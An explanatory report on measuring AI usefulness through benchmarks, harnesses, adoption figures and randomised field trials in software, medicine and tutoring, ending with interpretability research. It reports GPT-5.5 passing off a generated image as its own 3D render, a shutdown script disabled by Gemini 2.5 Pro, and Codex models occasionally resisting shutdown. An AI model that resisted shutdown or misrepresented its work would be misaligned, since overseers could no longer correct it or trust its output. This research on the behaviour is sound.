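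GDPval also gives the model all the information it needs, whereas an employee often has to work out what the boss wants and where the figures are. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor, mixes the relevant documents with files from unrelated projects, as on a real office computer. The best model in February 2026 scored 30%. However, the test's developers also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, so Brand and Burnham could not tell how well the tasks represented ordinary work.

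### Complete paid projects

The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans and web applications, and took the freelancers an average of 29 hours each. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* values them at more than $140,000 in total.

The AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the whole project. Human evaluators, told to think like a reasonable client, compare the result with the freelancer's. The project counts as automated if they consider the AI's version at least as good.

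The best agent automated 2.5% of projects when the index appeared in late 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, 38 successes would be consistent with a true rate of about 12% to 21%.

The organisers needed projects that evaluators could judge by looking or listening, so the index is not a random sample of remote work and leans towards multimedia. It also leaves out the discussions in which a client changes the brief or asks for corrections.

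The standard ignores price, so it may be stricter than a real client's. Clients paid an average of $600 for these projects, while the testers usually limited spending on each AI attempt to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A small shop might accept a slightly worse advertisement for a twelfth of the price.

| | GPQA | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Questions written for the exam | Tasks that professionals based on their work | Projects that clients had paid for |
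| Grader | Answer key | Professionals in the same occupation | People taking a client's point of view |
| Human comparison | Experts' score of 81.2% | A professional's finished work | The freelancer's finished work |
| High score | 93% (2025) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, by mid-2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval but 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests use tasks from real occupations and compare the model with a paid human, so someone could cite either score as proof of how well the model does practical work.

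Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the kind of work. Most GDPval tasks involve producing documents and spreadsheets, which language models handle better than animation or 3D design. The freelance projects are also longer, but length is a less convincing explanation. Models did worse on longer GDPval tasks, but their success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer. GDPval is therefore the more useful test for a company that wants help with quotes and reports, while the Remote Labor Index is more useful for an animation studio.

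### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Testers who agree on a task can still disagree about whether it is finished. SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, gives a model a reported problem from an open-source software project and counts it as solved if the model's code change passes a set of automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, also has to agree to merge the change into the official version.

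METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared passing SWE-bench's tests with winning maintainers' approval in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided approval rates by this baseline, so a model with 34% approval would receive an adjusted score of 50%.

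After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to fix the original problem.

The benchmark's tests are a reasonable though imperfect measure of whether a model can fix a particular fault. The benchmark has much weaker construct validity as a measure of whether a model can do a programmer's job, because that job includes writing code that other people can maintain. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, call a related property downstream validity, meaning that a better score brings better results in the work the test represents.

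The rejections don't show that the models were incapable of producing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally read the maintainers' comments and try again. The maintainers' standard would also be needlessly strict for someone who wants a small program to rename a thousand photographs and will delete the program afterwards.

Replacing human graders with AI can create a similar problem. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for its index and adjusted it to match human decisions about earlier AI models. The judge then rated 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects as acceptable, nearly three times the share that human graders accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this,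 which AI agents still did poorly. The automated judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it was more useful for comparing them than for estimating how much work they could do.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

Companies can measure how often AI completes the tasks their staff already give it, which avoids having to invent or collect test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reported how often agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

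Success rates varied greatly with the type of work. They were 79% for monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model), 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates for broader categories, including 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

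These are real tasks with consequences, but researchers decide which ones to delegate, and their choices change. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these changes may explain part of the improvement.

The table illustrates this with only two types of task. The October rates for monitoring and serving code are OpenAI's, and the other numbers are invented.

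| Case | Monitoring runs | Writing serving code | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, March | 20 tasks, 79% succeed | 80 tasks, 25% succeed | 36% |
| A, October | 60 tasks, 79% succeed | 40 tasks, 25% succeed | 57% |
| B, March | 80 tasks, 60% succeed | 20 tasks, 10% succeed | 50% |
| B, October | 30 tasks, 79% succeed | 70 tasks, 25% succeed | 41% |

In case A, the agents have not improved, but the overall figure rises by 21 points because researchers delegate more of the easy work. In case B, the agents have improved at both types of task, but the overall figure falls because researchers now trust them with harder work.

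Using the same mix of tasks for both months solves this problem. With equal numbers of each type, the score in case B would rise from 35% to 52%. OpenAI could do the same with its real data by reporting what October's agents would have scored on March's mix.

A changing mix of tasks probably doesn't explain all of OpenAI's improvement. Even its rate for serving code in the fall, 25%, was higher than its overall rate in March, 23%. This comparison is rough, because the rates by type may include tasks of other lengths. The mix may also have become harder, as in case B. OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) observed that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks.

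The reported success rate also depends on how OpenAI judges success. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Suppose that 46 of 100 tasks with clear outcomes succeeded and the classifier was unsure about another 50. The true success rate for all 150 tasks could then be anywhere from 31% to 64%. If OpenAI used the same method in November, the 46% is uncertain for the same reason, and it could also be too high if the AI judge was too generous.

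Test designers also choose whether to count every task equally. An agent that completes nine $100 logos but fails at a $9,100 animation has finished 90% of the projects and 9% of the work by value. A manager deciding how many designers to hire would want the figure by value.

### Model, software or human helper

A score on a practical task reflects the whole system, including the software around the model. Developers turn a language model into an agent by adding this software, often called a harness or scaffold, which gives the model tools, stores its notes and selects its input at each step.

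The harness, the software around a model, can greatly affect its score. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well an agent can discover the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), by the test's organisers, ARC Prize, compares the model's results in two harnesses. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% in the standard harness, which kept only the notes that the model chose to carry forward. A harness that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations raised this to 99.9%.

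A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. Many people then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol had used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so the newer model accounts for a large improvement but not the whole difference.

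The Remote Labor Index raises the same question, because its testers improved their software between late 2025 and July 2026. At first, agents had one hour for each project and little relevant software. Later they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a separate AI critic that reviewed their drafts. These changes may explain some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. But Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the testers had extended the time limit and added software, which suggests that better models account for much of the rise.

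In the September report, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An intervention may be a trivial "yes, continue" or the idea that saves the project, so counting interventions does not show how much of the credit the person deserves.

Credit for a result sometimes can't be divided neatly between a researcher and an AI system. Infobae reports that an OpenAI researcher had the main idea for an improvement to GPT-6.2 Astra, but the idea only began to work well after Codex, the company's coding agent, suggested a change. Ablating either contribution would have removed most of the benefit.

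On GDPval, the professionals who wrote the tasks had already done some of the work by deciding exactly what to ask for. A professional who uses the model's output also has to check it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the average time for someone who tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the task if it is not good enough:

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

On average, a professional needed 404 minutes to do a task without help and 109 minutes to check the model's work. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, and its work was good enough 39% of the time. If a professional has GPT-5 try each task first, checks the result, and does the task without help when the result isn't good enough, the expected time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes.

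GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as a professional, but a professional who checked its work and redid the failed tasks would have been only 12% faster than one working alone. Checking takes 27% as long as doing the task, so a model that succeeds less than 27% of the time wastes time. GPT-4o succeeded 12.5% of the time and would have increased the average time per task to 464 minutes. These estimates leave out the harm from serious mistakes that the checker misses. They also assume that the professional starts again after a failure, when repairing the model's draft might be quicker. Randomised trials can measure such effects directly.

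### Revenue and adoption

Revenue and adoption seem to solve the problem of which tasks to sample, because users choose the tasks and pay more for the ones they value. By these measures, general-purpose AI has been a clear success. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that generative AI had reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. It estimated that Americans were getting $172 billion a year in value from it beyond what they paid.

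Total revenue is good evidence that many people find AI products useful for something, but it combines payments for different tasks, such as a student's essay and a lawyer's contract review. It therefore does not show which tasks the products do well, or how their work compares with what people would have produced without them.

Adoption by companies has the same limits. Diario TI's *OpenAI detecta una brecha creciente en el uso empresarial de agentes* examined two reports that OpenAI published in August 2026 about its business customers. Weekly users of Codex in legal departments had increased 108-fold since February, but OpenAI did not publish the starting number, so the increase could mean growth from one user to 108 or from 100 to 10,800.

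OpenAI also compared companies by how many tokens, or small pieces of text, its models produced per user. It acknowledged that this was an imperfect measure of value, since a long answer isn't necessarily more useful than a short one.

Spending can be a misleading measure of performance when customers pay by the token, because they pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones. An agent that needs five attempts to fix a fault may bring in more revenue than one that fixes it on the first. In the ARC-AGI-3 results, Astra's best run in the standard harness cost about $26,000 but scored lower than the run that reached 99.9%, which cost about $19,000.

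In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices the company charges customers. That figure measures how much the researchers used the agents, and they were not spending their own money.

The company therefore also asked respondents what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers are more informative than the spending because they involve a sacrifice, though a hypothetical one. A team that actually lost 40% of its staff might find the agents less useful without the work some of those people had done.

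## What do field trials add to tests on sample tasks?

A field trial can measure how much difference a system makes to the people who use it. Tests on sample tasks score a model's output, but what a company or clinic gains also depends on whether its staff use the system, notice its mistakes and have time to act on its advice. A trial's results reflect all these factors, because people use the system in their own setting and researchers compare the results with what happens without it.

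### How a randomised trial works

Suppose a hospital offers an AI tool to any doctor who wants it, and the doctors who accept make fewer mistakes than the others. The tool may have helped them, or careful doctors may have been keener to try it. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool. If the groups are large, careful and careless doctors will end up in both in similar proportions, so a large difference in mistakes is probably due to the tool. The estimate is a simple subtraction:

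effect = average outcome with access − average outcome without access

Researchers can randomise tasks, people, or whole groups such as school classes. Randomising classes stops pupils from sharing the tool with the comparison group. But 1,000 pupils in 40 classes provide less information than 1,000 pupils assigned individually, because classmates share a teacher, and one excellent teacher can raise the scores of all 25 pupils in a class.

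Researchers usually compare everyone offered the system, including those who never used it, with everyone who was not offered it. This is called an intention-to-treat analysis. Leaving out the people who never used the system would undo the randomisation, since those who remained would be the keener ones. The analysis measures the effect of offering the system, which can be small just because few people used it.

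### Developers who felt faster but were slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial of AI coding tools, which is well known because its participants were wrong about their own speed. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

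The developers had to define each task before they learned whether they could use AI for it. Some earlier field studies had counted lines of code or finished changes, but those numbers can rise because AI writes longer code or because people split one job into two. METR instead measured the change in the time needed for tasks fixed in advance:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

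After adjustment for task difficulty, the estimate was that tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it. A two-hour task would have taken about two hours and 23 minutes. The estimate was imprecise because there were only 16 developers, and its confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

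The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6). But they did each task only once, so they could not compare how long the same task took with and without AI. Some also found working with AI less tiring, which may have made it feel faster.

Screen recordings suggest that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew their projects extremely well, and the AI lacked much of the unwritten knowledge they relied on. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might save time on new or unfamiliar projects. In an earlier experiment they cite, developers wrote a simple web server in 56% less time with AI.

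### METR's second trial

The 19% slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. METR began another trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low, because people had become unwilling to work without AI. Some developers refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant did not finish any of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it easier to refuse to take part.

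A trial can greatly underestimate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, or 27 of the 100 hours in total. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial will find a saving of 5% instead of 27%.

Some of this selection was already present in the first trial. One participating developer did not submit tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI (*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*). The same developer thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

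*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the second trial, tried to allow for the missing tasks and developers. It estimated a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high figure. The estimate is therefore more useful for seeing how much selection could have hidden than for measuring the true effect. Several developers also ran more than one AI agent at a time and worked on something else while they waited, so it was unclear how many hours to count for each task. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but had only weak evidence of how much. Developers have since moved to newer models than either trial tested.

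### Finding more cancers and preventing harm

Researchers also have to choose which outcome to measure, and a system can improve one outcome without clearly improving another. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results of a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each breast scan, as is standard in Europe. For the other half, an AI system sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas.

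Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. False alarms were about equally common. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), earlier results from the trial had shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The trial's main outcome, however, was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These cancers are often more aggressive than those that screening finds.

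| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 338 of 420 (80.5%) | 262 of 355 (73.8%) |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. The next screening might have found some of them in time. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment.

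The share of cancers found at screening can rise even if no woman avoids an interval cancer. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its share would still have been 338 out of 431, or 78%.

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. ecancer nevertheless reports the 12% reduction as an established effect.

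The trial met its goal of showing that interval cancers were at most 20% more common with AI. That result and the saving in radiologists' time give screening programmes with too few radiologists a good reason to consider the system. The evidence comes from one AI system and one type of scanner in one country. To show that AI-supported screening saves lives, researchers would have to follow many more women for longer.

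### Fewer errors in Kenyan clinics

Two trials at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, show a similar gap between better medical decisions and better health. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the notes that clinicians type during a visit. A red warning interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can ignore the advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Independent physicians rated the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer treatment error for about every 14 visits.

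These gains depended on more than the model. During the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then coached the clinicians and showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The 13% reduction was measured over the next seven weeks.

The physicians judged the written notes, not the visits. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more, and the largest improvement, 32%, was in recording the patient's history and examination. Some errors may therefore have disappeared from the notes without much change in the care. OpenAI also funded the study and employed several of its authors.

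When Penda called patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. Chance could easily explain this difference, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

Patients' behaviour was a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those given any medicine the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to go elsewhere for treatment (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted. A clinic that measured success by how many patients stayed could end up rewarding bad prescribing.

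*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported a second trial at Penda, with patients' health as the main outcome. Among more than 9,000 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the clinics contributed different shares of patients to each group. For example, one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other group.

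Experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes more highly. Reviews of older decision-support programs had also found improvements in doctors' performance more often than in patients' health.

Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so even a perfect tool could have prevented treatment failure in only about two patients out of 100. A trial would need roughly 73,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.8%, and more after accounting for patients who share a clinician. Clinicians also often disregarded the tool. Of 1,000 red warnings that experts reviewed, clinicians followed about 20% fully and ignored 23%.

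An average this close to zero does not rule out large benefits for a few patients. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinician named Njeri who heard an unusual sound in a baby's heart. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch a defect, which a specialist confirmed. Even a real benefit might not show up in a trial of 9,000 patients if it is this rare. But stories like Njeri's alone do not show how often the tool wastes a clinician's time or sends a healthy child to a specialist.

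### Three trials of AI tutors

Three trials published in 2026 gave very different results for AI tutors. The first, Google's *Teaching with Gemini*, took place in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the 48 classes used the Gemini tutor in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned.

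*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Students who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy, an educational website, during their existing remedial sessions. They could ask its AI tutor, Khanmigo, for hints.

In the third trial, at the University of Maryland in fall 2025, Jing Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors to teach with or without an AI study assistant built into their course websites. Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) describes the trial, and *AI la facultate*, from the Romanian news site Playtech, gives more of its figures.

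The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores vary. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The Maryland figure in SD comes from Liu and colleagues' working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (2026).

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | Middle-school students behind in mathematics | 2,379 undergraduates |
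| Role of the AI | Part of lessons led by a teacher | Optional help during required practice | Optional study assistant |
| Use | 69% used it for at least 12 hours | The median student messaged it on a third of practice days | 15% ever used it |
| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons | Other remedial teaching, often with software | Courses without the assistant |
| Outcome | Mathematics test written by an outside firm | School district's mathematics test | Final grades |
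| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD per year | −0.37 SD (4.12 points out of 100) in sections of the same courses |

The Sierra Leone result is encouraging but imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Google, which makes the tutor, ran the trial. Besides Gemini, the AI classes had devices, pair work and a set lesson structure, and the trial did not test these separately. A third group using the same devices and lesson structure with ordinary mathematics software would have helped isolate the tutor's effect.

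Google also estimated a gain of 0.38 SD for students who reached 12 hours of use. That is close to the 0.37 SD found by attributing the whole average gain to the 69% of students who reached 12 hours (0.258 ÷ 0.69). But at Google's separate estimate of 0.016 SD per hour, 12 hours would give only about 0.19 SD, half as much. The overall figure of 0.26 SD avoids this disagreement because it compares all the students, however much they used the tutor.

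In Tennessee, the gains were about what other research would predict for the same amount of practice on Khan Academy without AI. Students messaged the tutor in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The tutor may have helped when students used it properly, but the trial could not separate its effect from that of the exercises.

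Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, instead emphasises a gain of 0.14 SD in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. This is the estimated effect of a full year of active participation, so it is a reasonable figure for a school that expects its students to stay in the programme all year. It still measures the combined effect of the exercises and the tutor.

The Maryland result is harder to explain. Within the same courses, grades were 4.12 points lower out of 100 in sections where students had access to the assistant. If the assistant affected only the 14.6% who used it, those students would have had to lose an average of about 28 points each (4.12 ÷ 0.146). That is implausible, especially since about 40% of the users tried it only once.

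With only 30 instructors, a few strict markers in one group could have produced much of the difference. Instructors may also have taught differently once their courses had an assistant, and Maryland Today reports that students may have gone to office hours less often. Across all 2,379 students, the estimated drop of 2.88 points was not statistically significant. Students in both groups could use ChatGPT and other chatbots, so the trial tested the effect of adding one more chatbot.

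### Why the tutoring results differ

Much of the difference between the results in Sierra Leone and Tennessee may come from who decided when to use the AI. Teachers in Sierra Leone made it part of the lesson, while students in Tennessee had to notice that they were confused and then ask for help, which most seldom did. The comparison groups also differed. Many students in the Tennessee comparison group already had practice software, so the new programme had less room to improve on it.

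A tutor's design can also change its effect. Oreopoulos and Low cite a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave tutor-like guidance avoided this harm. At Maryland, about 74% of requests to the assistant were for answers, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

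Other results from 2026 make it even harder to generalise from the Maryland trial. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students over three semesters. The instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and learning improved, though students were no more engaged or satisfied than before. In *StudentBench* (2026), a controlled experiment with material from the GRE, the American graduate admissions exam, AI and human tutors produced equal gains.

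*StudentBench* put students into a tutoring session, so it mainly tested how well the AI could teach. The Tennessee trial also tested whether students would seek the AI's help during ordinary schoolwork. An AI tutor can do well on the first test and have little effect in the second. A school therefore needs evidence from a programme like the one it plans to run, and a developer improving the tutor needs to know whether it taught poorly or students didn't seek its help.

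### Slow trials and fast models

The Swedish mammography trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. Part of that delay was unavoidable, because the researchers had to wait two years to see who developed an interval cancer. PATH (2025), a global health organisation, announced the second Penda trial in March 2025. It finished enrolling patients that July, but its results did not appear until summer 2026, when much better models than GPT-4o were available. Agweyu and colleagues therefore call their findings a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do.

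Some findings should stay true longer than others as models improve. A newer model may give better medical advice, but patients with minor illnesses will still mostly recover without it. A more accurate tutor will not help students who never open it. Khan Academy began opening its tutor, Khanmigo, automatically in January 2026, near the end of the Tennessee trial, and that change may matter more than a better model.

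One way to deal with the delay is to run shorter trials and repeat them. The Sierra Leone trial lasted about two months and is the first of a planned series in several countries. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro partway through, and the classes used the newer version from then on. The result is therefore an average over two models, but a school using a product that keeps changing would also get more than one version.

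Quick trials still have the other difficulties of a trial, such as dropout. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports quick, practitioner-run trials of an AI tutor for science students in England. Students with the tutor scored 0.33 SD higher. However, 31% of the students who took the first test did not take the second, and the dropout rate was higher in the comparison group (33%) than in the tutor group (28%). The tutor will look better than it was if the comparison group lost mainly its stronger students, and worse if it lost mainly its weaker ones.

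In a staggered trial, everyone gets access to the system, but researchers randomly choose which group gets it first. They compare the two groups while only one has it. People may be more willing to take part if they know they will wait only a few weeks, and an organisation that can't train all its staff at once may have to stagger the introduction anyway. But the comparison ends when the second group gets access, so slow effects are easy to miss.

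*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) staggered access to an AI helper in a course on mathematical proofs. While only the first group had the helper, its homework scores were 2.6 points higher after adjustment for earlier homework. On a midterm exam without AI, the first group scored an estimated 2.5 points lower, though this difference could have been due to chance.

People who refuse to work without AI pose a harder problem. METR has considered shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more developers to accept random assignment. Giving every developer the same fixed tasks would stop them from withholding the ones where AI helps most, but the trial would be less realistic because they wouldn't be working on their own projects. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would also reduce this withholding, but even more developers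 would probably refuse to take part.

Researchers could instead randomise people between two AI tools, or between an old version and a new one. Developers who will not give up AI for a month might still accept a randomly assigned tool or version. Such a trial would help a company that already uses AI decide whether to pay for an upgrade, but it would not show how much faster developers work with AI than without it.

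## Should safety research be judged by success on practical tasks?

Performance on practical tasks is a good way to judge safety methods for use on today's AI models. It is weaker evidence about methods meant for much more capable models, because those models don't exist yet to test them on. Researchers who worry about future models can practise on the problems current ones have, or try to understand how models work and hope the knowledge will be useful later. In December 2025 a well-known team announced that it was moving from trying to understand models deeply to working on practical problems, which started an argument about how safety research should measure its progress.

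### Looking inside a language model

The team works on interpretability, the study of why a model produces the outputs it does. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, not by a programmer. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record every activation, but the activations aren't labelled with what they represent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the network is computing, much as an engineer might take apart a machine whose plans are lost.

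Researchers first hoped to find one neuron for each concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), a plain-language guide, explains that networks seemed to represent concepts with combinations of neurons instead. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", while 1 and 3 might mean "chair". This lets a network represent far more concepts than it has neurons.

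A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that searches for these combinations. It rewrites a list of activations, x, as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each direction d, known as a feature, is a candidate concept, and f is its strength, which is zero for most features on any one text. In the standard version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

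‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, or how far the sum is from the real activations. The second discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose a network has two neurons and the dictionary has three directions, called features: cat (1, 0), chair (0, 1) and bread (0.7, 0.7). The activations (2.1, 2.1) could mean 2.1 units of cat plus 2.1 of chair, or 3 units of bread. Both reproduce the activations exactly, but training favours the smaller total strength, which is 3 for bread and 4.2 for cat plus chair. To name a feature, researchers then read the texts that activate it most strongly.

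The formula doesn't guarantee that a feature's name is right. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but could also activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no logical connection. Different teams that mapped the same model also got different results.

### The case for proxy tasks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explained why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team still wanted to help the world prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, but no longer thought that aiming for near-complete understanding of networks was the best way to do that.

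They recommend starting a project with a "North Star", a final goal that matters for safety, such as catching a model that secretly works against its developers. The researchers then choose a proxy task that is measurable, can be attempted on today's models, and tracks progress towards the goal. To check the choice, they should ask whether succeeding at the task would convince them that they had come closer to the goal.

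Once researchers have a task, they should try the simplest methods first. Nanda and colleagues give the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of mathematics problems, even when asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the team read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

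The changed prompt is important evidence because a written chain of thought can leave out the real reason for an action. But it does not settle the question for every model, because the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but Nanda and colleagues advise them to set a time limit. Their own team aims to learn within two weeks whether a direction is promising. When the time runs out, the researchers should show that their findings help with some proxy task. If they can't, they should extend the project once at most. The task may be as modest as testing a prediction that follows from their explanation and could turn out to be false. A project can therefore pass without producing anything useful, as long as the understanding matters for the final goal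 and the project tests whether that understanding is real.

### What practical tasks showed about sparse autoencoders

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and mostly judged them by how well they reconstructed activations using few features. In one such test, researchers replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Suppose the model's prediction error is normally 3.0, rises to 10.0 when researchers erase the layer's activations, and is 3.7 with the reconstruction. The autoencoder has recovered 6.3 of the 7 points lost, or 90%.

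A new design might raise this from 90% to 93%, but it is unclear what anyone could do with the improvement. Nanda and colleagues could not say how small the error had to be for the features to be useful, and they thought they had learned little from six months of this work.

They learned more from tasks with a baseline. The usual one was a linear probe, which detects a chosen property of the text from a weighted sum of the activations:

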